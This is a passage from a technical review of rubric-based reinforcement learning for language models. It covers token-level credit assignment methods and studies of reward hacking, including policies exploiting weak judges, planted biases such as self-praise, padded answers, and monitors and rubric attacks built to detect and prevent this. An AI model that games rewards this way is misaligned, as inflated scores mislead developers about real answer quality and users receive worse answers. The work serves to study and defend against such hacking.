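Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 400 steps on the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. They trained a separate policy for each subject and used groups of eight answers. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 55.3 before training to 60.3 with the ordinary weighted sum and 64.5 with CoCA. The strongest rival, HeRL, which has the policy revise failed answers using the criteria they missed, scored 61.4. POW3R, which adapts the weights of the criteria, scored 61.1.

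This is firmer evidence than most of the comparisons of credit-assignment methods. Across three training runs, the seven-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.17 points for CoCA and 0.24 for the weighted sum. The judge that supplied the rewards, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the tests, but CoCA still led the weighted sum by 3.4 points when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the same answers. Accuracy also rose on two benchmarks with known answers, from 73.8 to 77.6 on MedQA and from 51.6 to 54.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The gain over the weighted sum was about as large with Qwen3-4B (4.1 points) but much smaller with Olmo3-7B (1.3 points).

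In medicine, CoCA's answers grew much longer than those from training with the weighted sum, so some of the gain on medical rubrics may come from including more content. In science, CoCA's answers ended up shorter and still scored higher.

Zhu and colleagues also compared verdicts before and after training. In medicine, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3 per cent of the criteria that the untrained model had missed, compared with 36.7 per cent for the model trained with the weighted sum. The CoCA model no longer met 8.6 per cent of the criteria that the untrained model had met, compared with 10.8 per cent for the weighted-sum model.

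The ablations change either the token weights or the measure behind them. All the figures are averages over the same seven benchmarks.

| Token weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoCA | 64.5 |
| Even weights (the ordinary weighted sum) | 60.3 |
| One set of weights, averaged over the selected criteria | 61.7 |
| CoCA's weights, shuffled among the tokens | 53.1 |
| Reverse KL divergence as the measure | 61.7 |
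| Forward KL divergence as the measure | 59.2 |
| Change in the log-probability of the written token | 54.2 |

Averaging the weights over the criteria kept 1.4 of the 4.2 points that CoCA gained over even weights. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from matching each criterion with its own tokens, not just from concentrating on tokens that the rubric affects. Shuffling left the policy worse than it was before training, much as random relevance scores did in the tests of RTT, the method from *Rubrics to Tokens*.

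The last measure probably fails because its weight rises with the change in log-probability. If the prompt forbids an unsafe medicine, the policy gives the medicine's name a lower probability, so the name receives the least blame. The KL rows are harder to interpret because KL divergence has no upper limit, so the same $\beta$ can concentrate credit far more strongly, and Zhu and colleagues do not report choosing a separate $\beta$ for each measure.

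### Rubrics written from the policy's own attempts

CoCA requires a rubric and a verdict on every criterion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start without either in *Using Experience Twice*. Their method, Online Rubric Self-Distillation (ORSD), trains agents on tasks where a program can measure success and uses a rubric only to work out which steps mattered.

For each task, the policy makes eight attempts. It then reads all eight, without seeing their rewards, and independently writes four candidate rubrics of five to eight criteria each. A separate judge, Qwen3.5-Plus, scores every attempt on every criterion. For each rubric, the program calculates the rank correlation between the attempts' average scores and their rewards. It keeps the rubric with the highest correlation. In one shopping task, the program kept a rubric that required the agent to check that the price was under $30 and rejected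 one that only mentioned "price requirements".

The program then puts the chosen rubric in the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token the policy wrote. The advantage of token $t$ in attempt $i$ is

$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\alpha\big[\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\mathcal B,y_{i,<t})-\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\big]$$

where $A_i$ is the GRPO advantage, $x$ the task, $\mathcal B$ the rubric, $y_{i,<t}$ everything in the attempt before the token, and $\alpha=0.01$. A token that becomes more probable with the rubric gains credit and one that becomes less probable loses it. If the rubric doubles a token's probability, the correction is 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007. If it cuts the probability to a hundredth, the correction is −0.046. Since GRPO advantages are often close to 1 in size, the correction seldom changes a token's sign unless the attempt was near the group's average.

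Wu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 1.7B | WebShop, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.9 | 74.1 | 55.4 | 66.2 |
| One rubric per task, written before training | not reported | not reported | 58.2 | 72.3 |
| One new rubric at each step, no selection | not reported | not reported | 60.9 | 67.6 |
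| Random choice among four new rubrics | not reported | not reported | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| ORSD | 66.0 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 77.1 |

Choosing at random among four independently written rubrics is equivalent to writing one, so the two rows should differ only by chance. They differ by 1.3 points with the 1.7B model and 2.3 with the 4B model. The benefit of selection is well above this chance difference for the 4B model but doubtful for the 1.7B model.

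A rank correlation is also undefined when every attempt gets the same reward, which happens easily with ALFWorld's success-or-failure rewards, and Wu and colleagues do not specify what the program does in that case. They also did not shuffle the corrections among the tokens, so the experiments show that adding the corrections helped but give no direct evidence that the corrections reached the right steps.

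### Suppressed criteria

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, look for criteria that GRPO discourages even though some answers meet them. They call a criterion suppressed if the advantages of the answers that meet it add up to less than zero, or to exactly zero when at most half the group meets it. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, a negative total means that those answers averaged a lower reward than the group as a whole.

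In their example, four answers earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. Only the two 4-point answers meet a one-point criterion. Each has an advantage of −0.23, which gives the criterion a total of −0.46, so training discourages the text that met it. The same happened to the urgent-care advice in the fever group when the only veto was on the unsafe medicine.

When Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, over 25 per cent of prompts had at least one suppressed criterion at every stage of training. In science the share was 6 to 8 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (2026), put the medical figure at over 57 per cent. The definition is almost the same in both versions, so the drop probably reflects a change in the data or the set-up. A designer should measure the rate on their own rubric before relying on either figure.

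Their method, CriPO, finds the text to protect by giving the policy its own below-average answer with an instruction to change or delete whatever meets the suppressed criteria. The program then computes the probability of each original token under that instruction and selects up to ten tokens per answer with a probability below 0.1. It skips answers longer than 2,048 tokens. The selected tokens get an advantage of zero if an above-average answer also meets each of these criteria, and 0.1 otherwise.

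CriPO handles criteria that no answer in the group meets separately. The policy is given the best answer and up to three of these unmet criteria, and an added loss trains it to imitate the resulting probabilities without that help. The loss applies only to the tokens whose probabilities shift most, with enough tokens included to cover 95 per cent of the total shift. In one batch, this was about a third of the tokens.

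With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, CriPO raised the average over five medical and science benchmarks from 61.2 under GRPO to 64.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 69.1 to 72.4 for Qwen3-4B. The next table shows the effect of each part of CriPO, with Qwen3-4B as the policy and Qwen3-32B as the judge for both training and testing.

| Training | Medical test set | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 62.7 |
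| GRPO and imitation for missing criteria | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| The same, with randomly chosen tokens corrected | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| CriPO | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| CriPO, selected tokens always set to zero | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| DAPO | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| DAPO and CriPO | 68.4 | 69.2 |

Most of the improvement over GRPO comes from imitation. Correcting the selected tokens was 1.5 and 0.5 points better than correcting random ones, but each was run only once, so this is weak evidence that the method selects the right text. Switching from GRPO to DAPO helped more than adding CriPO to GRPO.

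Some suppression also comes from a real conflict between criteria. A quarter of the suppressed criteria that Xia and colleagues catalogued ask for conciseness, and short answers tend to get lower rewards because they cover fewer of the other criteria. Protecting ten tokens in a short answer does little to keep later answers short. CriPO's answers were longer than GRPO's, and in medicine the correction lengthened them noticeably.

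### Training without a judge

CriPO uses imitation to supplement the reward. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main training signal, without a judge during training. The policy with the rubric in its prompt acts as a teacher for the same policy without it, and training brings their probabilities closer on answers that the policy wrote unaided. The policy thus learns to reproduce the shift in probability that the rubric causes, and the shift is not used to decide where a verdict should apply. This avoids the expense of judging, but the policy never gets a verdict on whether its answer met a criterion.

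The teacher does tend to write better answers. With missing criteria in its prompt, Qwen3-4B's best of four answers scored 14 to 15 points higher than its ordinary answer in the tests of Xia and colleagues, although picking the best of four explains part of that lead. But Zhu and colleagues prove that imitating a better teacher can still lower the expected reward. For a small step of size $\eta$ at one token, they show that the reward changes by approximately

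$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim P}\!\left(R(a),\ \log\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the policy, $Q$ the teacher and $R(a)$ the reward for choosing token $a$. Their example has three possible tokens. The table adds the result of a step with $\eta=0.1$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Policy | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
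| Policy after a small step | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.257 |
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.325 |

The policy loses probability on the decent second token faster than it gains probability on the best one. In this example the loss is temporary, because a policy that fully matched the teacher would reach 0.325. The proof shows that imitation can go wrong locally, but does not by itself explain a lasting decline.

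Experiments did show such declines. Self-distillation alone lowered the average from 55.3 to 50.4 in the CoCA experiments, and from 64.2 to 60.1 for Qwen3-4B in the CriPO experiments. Adding it to the weighted sum lowered the CoCA paper's result from 60.3 to 56.7. But these were general self-distillation baselines, built by people proposing other methods, and none tested Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation. The two papers also share three authors and build on the same public code, so their tests are not fully independent.

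ORSD provides contrary evidence. Xia and colleagues derive that a correction of the form ORSD uses has the same average effect on a token as a reverse-KL imitation loss. ORSD therefore amounts to GRPO with a little self-distillation, which helped in its own experiments. It may have helped because ORSD keeps only rubrics that agree with the rewards, or because its tasks have reliable rewards to begin with. In CriPO, the choice of tokens was decisive. Applying the imitation loss to every token lowered the score on the medical test set from 63.1 to 58.3, hardly better than GRPO, and doubling the loss did not help.

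### Does a shift in probability mark responsibility?

All these methods assume that the tokens whose probabilities change in response to a criterion are the ones that determined the verdict. Zhu and colleagues tested this most directly. They sampled 500 criterion-answer pairs in medicine and 500 in science, and had GPT-6 Astra mark the words that express or support what the criterion covers. They reviewed 100 pairs in each subject by hand. The table gives the share of pairs in which the average divergence was higher on the marked words than on the rest.

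| Marked words compared with the rest | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Higher at all | 97.6% | 100% |
| At least 1.5 times as high | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| At least twice as high | 47.0% | 61.6% |
| At least three times as high | 19.2% | 31.6% |

Marked words almost always have the higher average divergence, but often by a modest amount. CoCA's weights also depend on the difference between divergences, not their ratio. If the averages were 0.02 and 0.01, marked words would be twice as high, but with $\beta=5$ a token at the higher value would get only 5 per cent more weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that CoCA puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than equal weights would if $\beta$ is below $8\Delta/b^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the averages and $b$ is the range of divergences in the answer. If the range were the full 0.69, the guarantee would require a difference of at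 least 0.30 at $\beta=5$. The annotations confirm that $\Delta$ is positive, but not that it is large enough for the guarantee. The test also provides little evidence about omissions, since annotators can only mark words that are in the answer.

Only 21.5 per cent of the 8,497 tokens that CriPO selected carried medical or other content, while 44.3 per cent were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and 15.4 per cent were words like "the" and "of". But formatting can matter. In one answer, CriPO selected a heading marker and the word "Explanation" just after the name of a drug, where the policy went on to explain its answer instead of stopping. In another, it selected only "Pred" from "Prednisone", because the rest of the name follows almost automatically.

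Probability shifts therefore tend to mark the point where an answer could have gone another way, which often comes before the words a reader would underline. This may help training, because changing a choice also affects what follows from it.

Criteria that forbid something are harder to handle because an answer meets them by leaving something out. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer may contain no text to protect. Their method still selected an average of 3.7 tokens for these criteria, nearly as many as the 4.0 for criteria about medical facts. Many of those tokens are probably irrelevant.

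Some shifts are unrelated to the content of the criterion. Xia and colleagues found larger shifts near the beginning and end of an answer, where an instruction to revise can itself change the policy's token probabilities. They exclude the first and last 1 per cent of tokens from the imitation loss. A designer could estimate these unrelated shifts by inserting an unrelated criterion of similar length, then subtract them from the shifts measured with the real criterion.

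A more basic limit is what the policy has learned. If it has not learned that the medicine in answer C is unsafe for a four-week-old baby, an instruction to avoid unsafe medicines will barely change the probability of the medicine's name, and the blame will spread over the whole answer or fall on some other sentence. Naming the medicine in the criterion would help. The judge may have detected the danger, but these methods take only the verdict from the judge and rely on the policy to locate the fault, so they are least reliable on faults that the policy cannot detect. Wu and colleagues make the related point that the shift in ORSD measures how the policy responds to the rubric, not whether a token is correct.

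### Costs and the missing comparison

Reading relevance from the policy adds little training time. A step with CoCA took 349 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, 3.8 per cent longer than the 336 seconds for the weighted sum. Generating and judging the answers took 85.7 per cent of the step. Running CoCA on all the criteria instead of two improved the average by at most half a point. CriPO took 7 per cent longer than GRPO and used more memory, in one case 36.5 gigabytes per GPU instead of 25.7.

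ORSD probably requires more computation, because for every task the policy writes four rubrics and the judge scores eight attempts against each, which takes 160 to 256 verdicts. Wu and colleagues compare methods after equal numbers of attempts and do not report the difference in computing time.

RTT also added modest training overhead, but it first needs labelled examples and a trained discriminator. Using the policy's own probabilities avoids that preparation, which is its clearest advantage, especially in a new subject where no labels exist.

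It is unknown whether they also locate relevant text better than RTT, because the experiments with CoCA, ORSD and CriPO all leave RTT out. The nearest comparison is between CoCA and *CoRT*, which uses relevance scores to redistribute a single advantage for the whole answer. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, CoCA averaged 64.5 and CoRT 60.7. This supports giving each criterion a separate budget, but it doesn't test the source of the relevance scores, because both methods get them from the policy. To compare sources, a researcher could keep CoCA's budgets and replace the divergences with scores from RTT's discriminator, choosing $\beta$ separately for each source.

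## Checking whether answers improved or only scores

A rubric reward can rise during training even if the answers don't improve. The judge may pass criteria that an answer doesn't meet, which a better judge would fix. But a better judge doesn't help when every verdict is already correct and the rubric leaves out something important, such as the ban on unsafe medicines in the fever example.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They changed the judge while keeping the answers and rubrics the same to find judge errors, then kept the judges and removed the rubrics to find gaps in the rubrics.

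### One judge for training, three for checking

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers from saved checkpoints, but its grades were not used as rewards.

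On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched those of the panel's majority 92.1 per cent of the time in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched 82.9 per cent of the time in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science. Most of its errors were undeserved passes, which made up 10.3 per cent of its medical verdicts and 19.8 per cent of its science verdicts.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly passed since the last checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

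$$E_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums cover every criterion of 300 test prompts. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge newly passed criterion $k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejected it.

| Subject | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

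These rates are easy to misread because the judge also passes some criteria by chance. Suppose 70 criteria stay unmet and the judge wrongly passes each with probability 0.15 at every checkpoint. Between two checkpoints, it would newly pass about nine of them. If the policy also learned to meet five other criteria of equal weight, the exploitation rate would be 64 per cent, and it would be higher if the policy learned fewer. The rate can therefore rise because real progress has slowed, even if the policy exploits the judge no more than before.

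Other measurements provide stronger evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was down to 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4 per cent to 29.3 at step 200 and then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of the gain, although the paper reports a quarter. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. So training with the weaker judge improved the policy for a while, but the training reward did not show that the improvement had stopped. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in the exploitation rate.

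The panel can be wrong too. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, when compared with about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5 for the two subjects, but GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same as the panel's members, at 80.2 and 80.1. So when the panel rejects a pass by GPT-OSS-120B, it is unclear which of them is right.

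Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 undeserved passes by cause. In 36.0 per cent, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6 per cent, the judge acted as if the answer had said something it hadn't, much like the vacuous credit that *MetaRubric* tries to prevent. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or just the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the causes were split in nearly the same proportions for both judges. Splitting compound criteria would probably prevent many of the errors where an answer met only part of a criterion, whichever of the two judges is used.

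### A warning signal without a judge

Grading every checkpoint with three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs only the policy. The policy writes ten answers $o$ to each prompt $x$ with the rubric $C$ in its prompt. The program then measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

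Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This self-internalization gap is negative on average and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stalled or reversed partway through, so a developer could have used it to stop training in time.

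It can't reveal a gap in the rubric, though. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving until the end of training, but judges grading without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's.

### Correct verdicts, worse answers

For that comparison, the panel judged pairs of answers to 500 medical prompts, one from the untrained model and one from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

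| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 8.6 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the satisfaction rate for the inclusion criteria from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the rate for the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. As answers to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to make more wrong claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The evidence is correlational,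 since nobody trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

The judging without a rubric was also not fully neutral, because the instructions asked for a conciseness rating and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medicine, but it favours the untrained model. No people compared the answers. On HealthBench's prompts, where training lengthened the answers less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

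Switching the training judge from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Each figure comes from one training run.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases a policy will exploit, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment, CHERRL, where they choose the bias themselves. One judge grades the answer on the rubric as usual, and a second looks for a planted feature:

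$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present. With $\alpha=0.5$, an answer that scores 0.5 on the rubric and has the feature ties with a perfect answer without it.

The planted features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature. Wang and colleagues define the start of hacking as the first step when both the average bonus and the feature's frequency in high-scoring answers pass set thresholds.

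| Dataset and planted feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each dataset, the policy found features with higher ratios sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check early in training which stylistic habits accompany high scores and monitor those first.

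A gain over the untrained model doesn't rule out hacking. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that learned self-praise dropped to 36.1, but those that learned the words or the closing phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2, still above the untrained model. On VerInstruct, the policy that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 with clean training. Yet it scored higher than the cleanly trained policy on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, perhaps because Arena-Hard's judge also gives self-praise higher scores.

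Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking without seeing the clean score. It compares early and late answers, guesses what trick the model has learned, and narrows down when the trick took hold. Its estimates of that point were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from 16 checkpoints separately, missed the hacking in three runs. Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on runs with hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

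CHERRL can't reveal biases in the clean judge itself. At 24 training steps, two of the researchers graded the answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095.

### Errors that judges share

Checking a judge with another judge works only if the two make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs. The yes-or-no verdicts of three inexpensive language models matched the labels 76 to 79 per cent of the time for chemistry answers and 70 to 80 per cent for HealthBench.

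They also tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. Where one of them, Jev, made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. Larger models from the same companies repeated the errors. Some of these cases may reflect faults in the human labels or grading conventions missing from the judges' instructions, so the figures probably overstate how often judges are wrong together.

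A second judge does less to improve a veto when it shares the first judge's errors. If two judges each wrongly report a violation in 10 per cent of clean answers and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent of clean answers. If the second judge repeats nine in ten of the first one's errors, both will be wrong on 9 per cent, so requiring them to agree hardly reduces false alarms. Token-level credit has the same limit because it also depends on the verdict. So does Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, because if all three members give the same undeserved pass as the training judge, that pass counts as real progress.

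Judges may be especially poor at detecting padding. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for grading and training with rubrics. In its test, Gemini-3-Flash identified 70 per cent of the answers labelled too short but only 14 per cent of those labelled too long. The test used 100 synthetic conversations, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Rao and Callison-Burch used the same framework and had two judges grade reports from three research agents against 931 criteria across 65 questions. The table gives the weighted share of criteria met.

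| Agent | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The order is the same with both judges, but OpenAI's score differs by 0.15 between them, which is more than most training methods gain. Gemini DeepResearch's lead over OpenAI's agent is statistically significant with the first judge but not with the second. The judges disagreed on 28 per cent of criteria for critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria on lists or depth. A developer who regrades a trained policy with a second judge should therefore regrade the baseline with that judge too and compare the two scores.

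### Attacking a rubric before training

A designer can also search for gaps in a rubric before a policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. One language model tries to write a bad answer that passes every criterion. The attack succeeds if the judge passes the answer on every criterion and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In the fever example, answer C is a successful attack on the rubric without V, and adding V would repair the rubric.

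Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. The average over nine test sets was 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one go, 74.0 per cent for the best rival method and 77.1 per cent for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's average fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects and didn't write an answer, so writing a concrete bad answer seems to help. The rubrics grew only slightly, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark.

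The benefit in training was smaller. The length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6 to 24.3 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent using the best rival's rubrics. The lead was 1.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.3 with Qwen3-4B. These results are only indirect evidence that the policies exploited their rubrics less. The repair step doesn't check that a good answer keeps its score, so an overly strict criterion could get through if the reviewing model misses it. A designer who has a reference answer could check for this by grading that answer after every revision.

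### A practical set of tests

No single test covers every way in which a score can mislead, so a developer needs several with different blind spots.

| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria written by other people | Gains confined to the training rubric | Faults that neither rubric covers; judge errors |
| Independent judge, same rubric | Undeserved passes by the training judge | Errors both judges make; gaps in the rubric |
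| Comparison without a rubric | Faults that no criterion mentions | Subtle factual errors; biases of the judge |
| Human raters | Biases that language models share | Faults outside the raters' expertise; small differences |
| Equal answer lengths | Gains that come only from writing more | Padding within the limit; harm from length itself |
| Several training runs | Differences due to chance | Exploits that every run learns |
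| Edited answers | Rewards that ignore real faults or respond to irrelevant changes | Tricks that nobody thought to try |

The people who write held-out criteria shouldn't see the training rubric, or they may repeat its omissions. In the ProRubric experiments, physicians' criteria showed a decline that criteria like those used in training did not. For comparisons without a rubric, the judge should see each pair of answers in both orders. It also helps to run the comparison with and without an instruction about length, to see how much the instruction changes the result.

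Human raters are most useful on a random sample and on cases where the automatic tests disagree. If they compare 200 pairs of answers with no ties, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a small study can confirm a large improvement but can't rank two similar methods.

A developer can equalise lengths by giving both models the same word limit or by comparing only pairs of answers that are similar in length. The developer also needs to test the unrestricted answers, because users will read those.

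The baseline needs repeated training runs too. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is one point and each method has three runs, the two methods' average scores must differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The edit test works as in the ProRubric experiments. Here are some edits for answer D in the fever example, which earns 0.7 under the rubric without V:

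| Edit to answer D | Reward if the verdicts are correct |
|---|---|
| Delete the advice to seek urgent care | 0.2 |
| Replace the list of warning signs with "watch for warning signs" | 0.5 |
| Paraphrase the whole answer | 0.7 |
| Add "this answer covers everything you need" | 0.7 |
| Add an unsafe medicine | 0.7 |

Any other reward in the first four rows points to a judge error. In the last row, the verdicts are correct but the reward is still wrong, so the fault is in the rubric. Training can also produce near-identical answers, so nobody has to create them by editing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes searching the model's coding attempts for similar patches with inconsistent grades, and checking whether successful attempts had exploited gaps in the tests.

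The results also suggest what to fix. If an independent judge rejects many of the new passes, the developer should change the judge used in training or reword the criteria. If the independent judge accepts them but people prefer the untrained model's answers, the rubric needs new criteria or a different rule for combining them.
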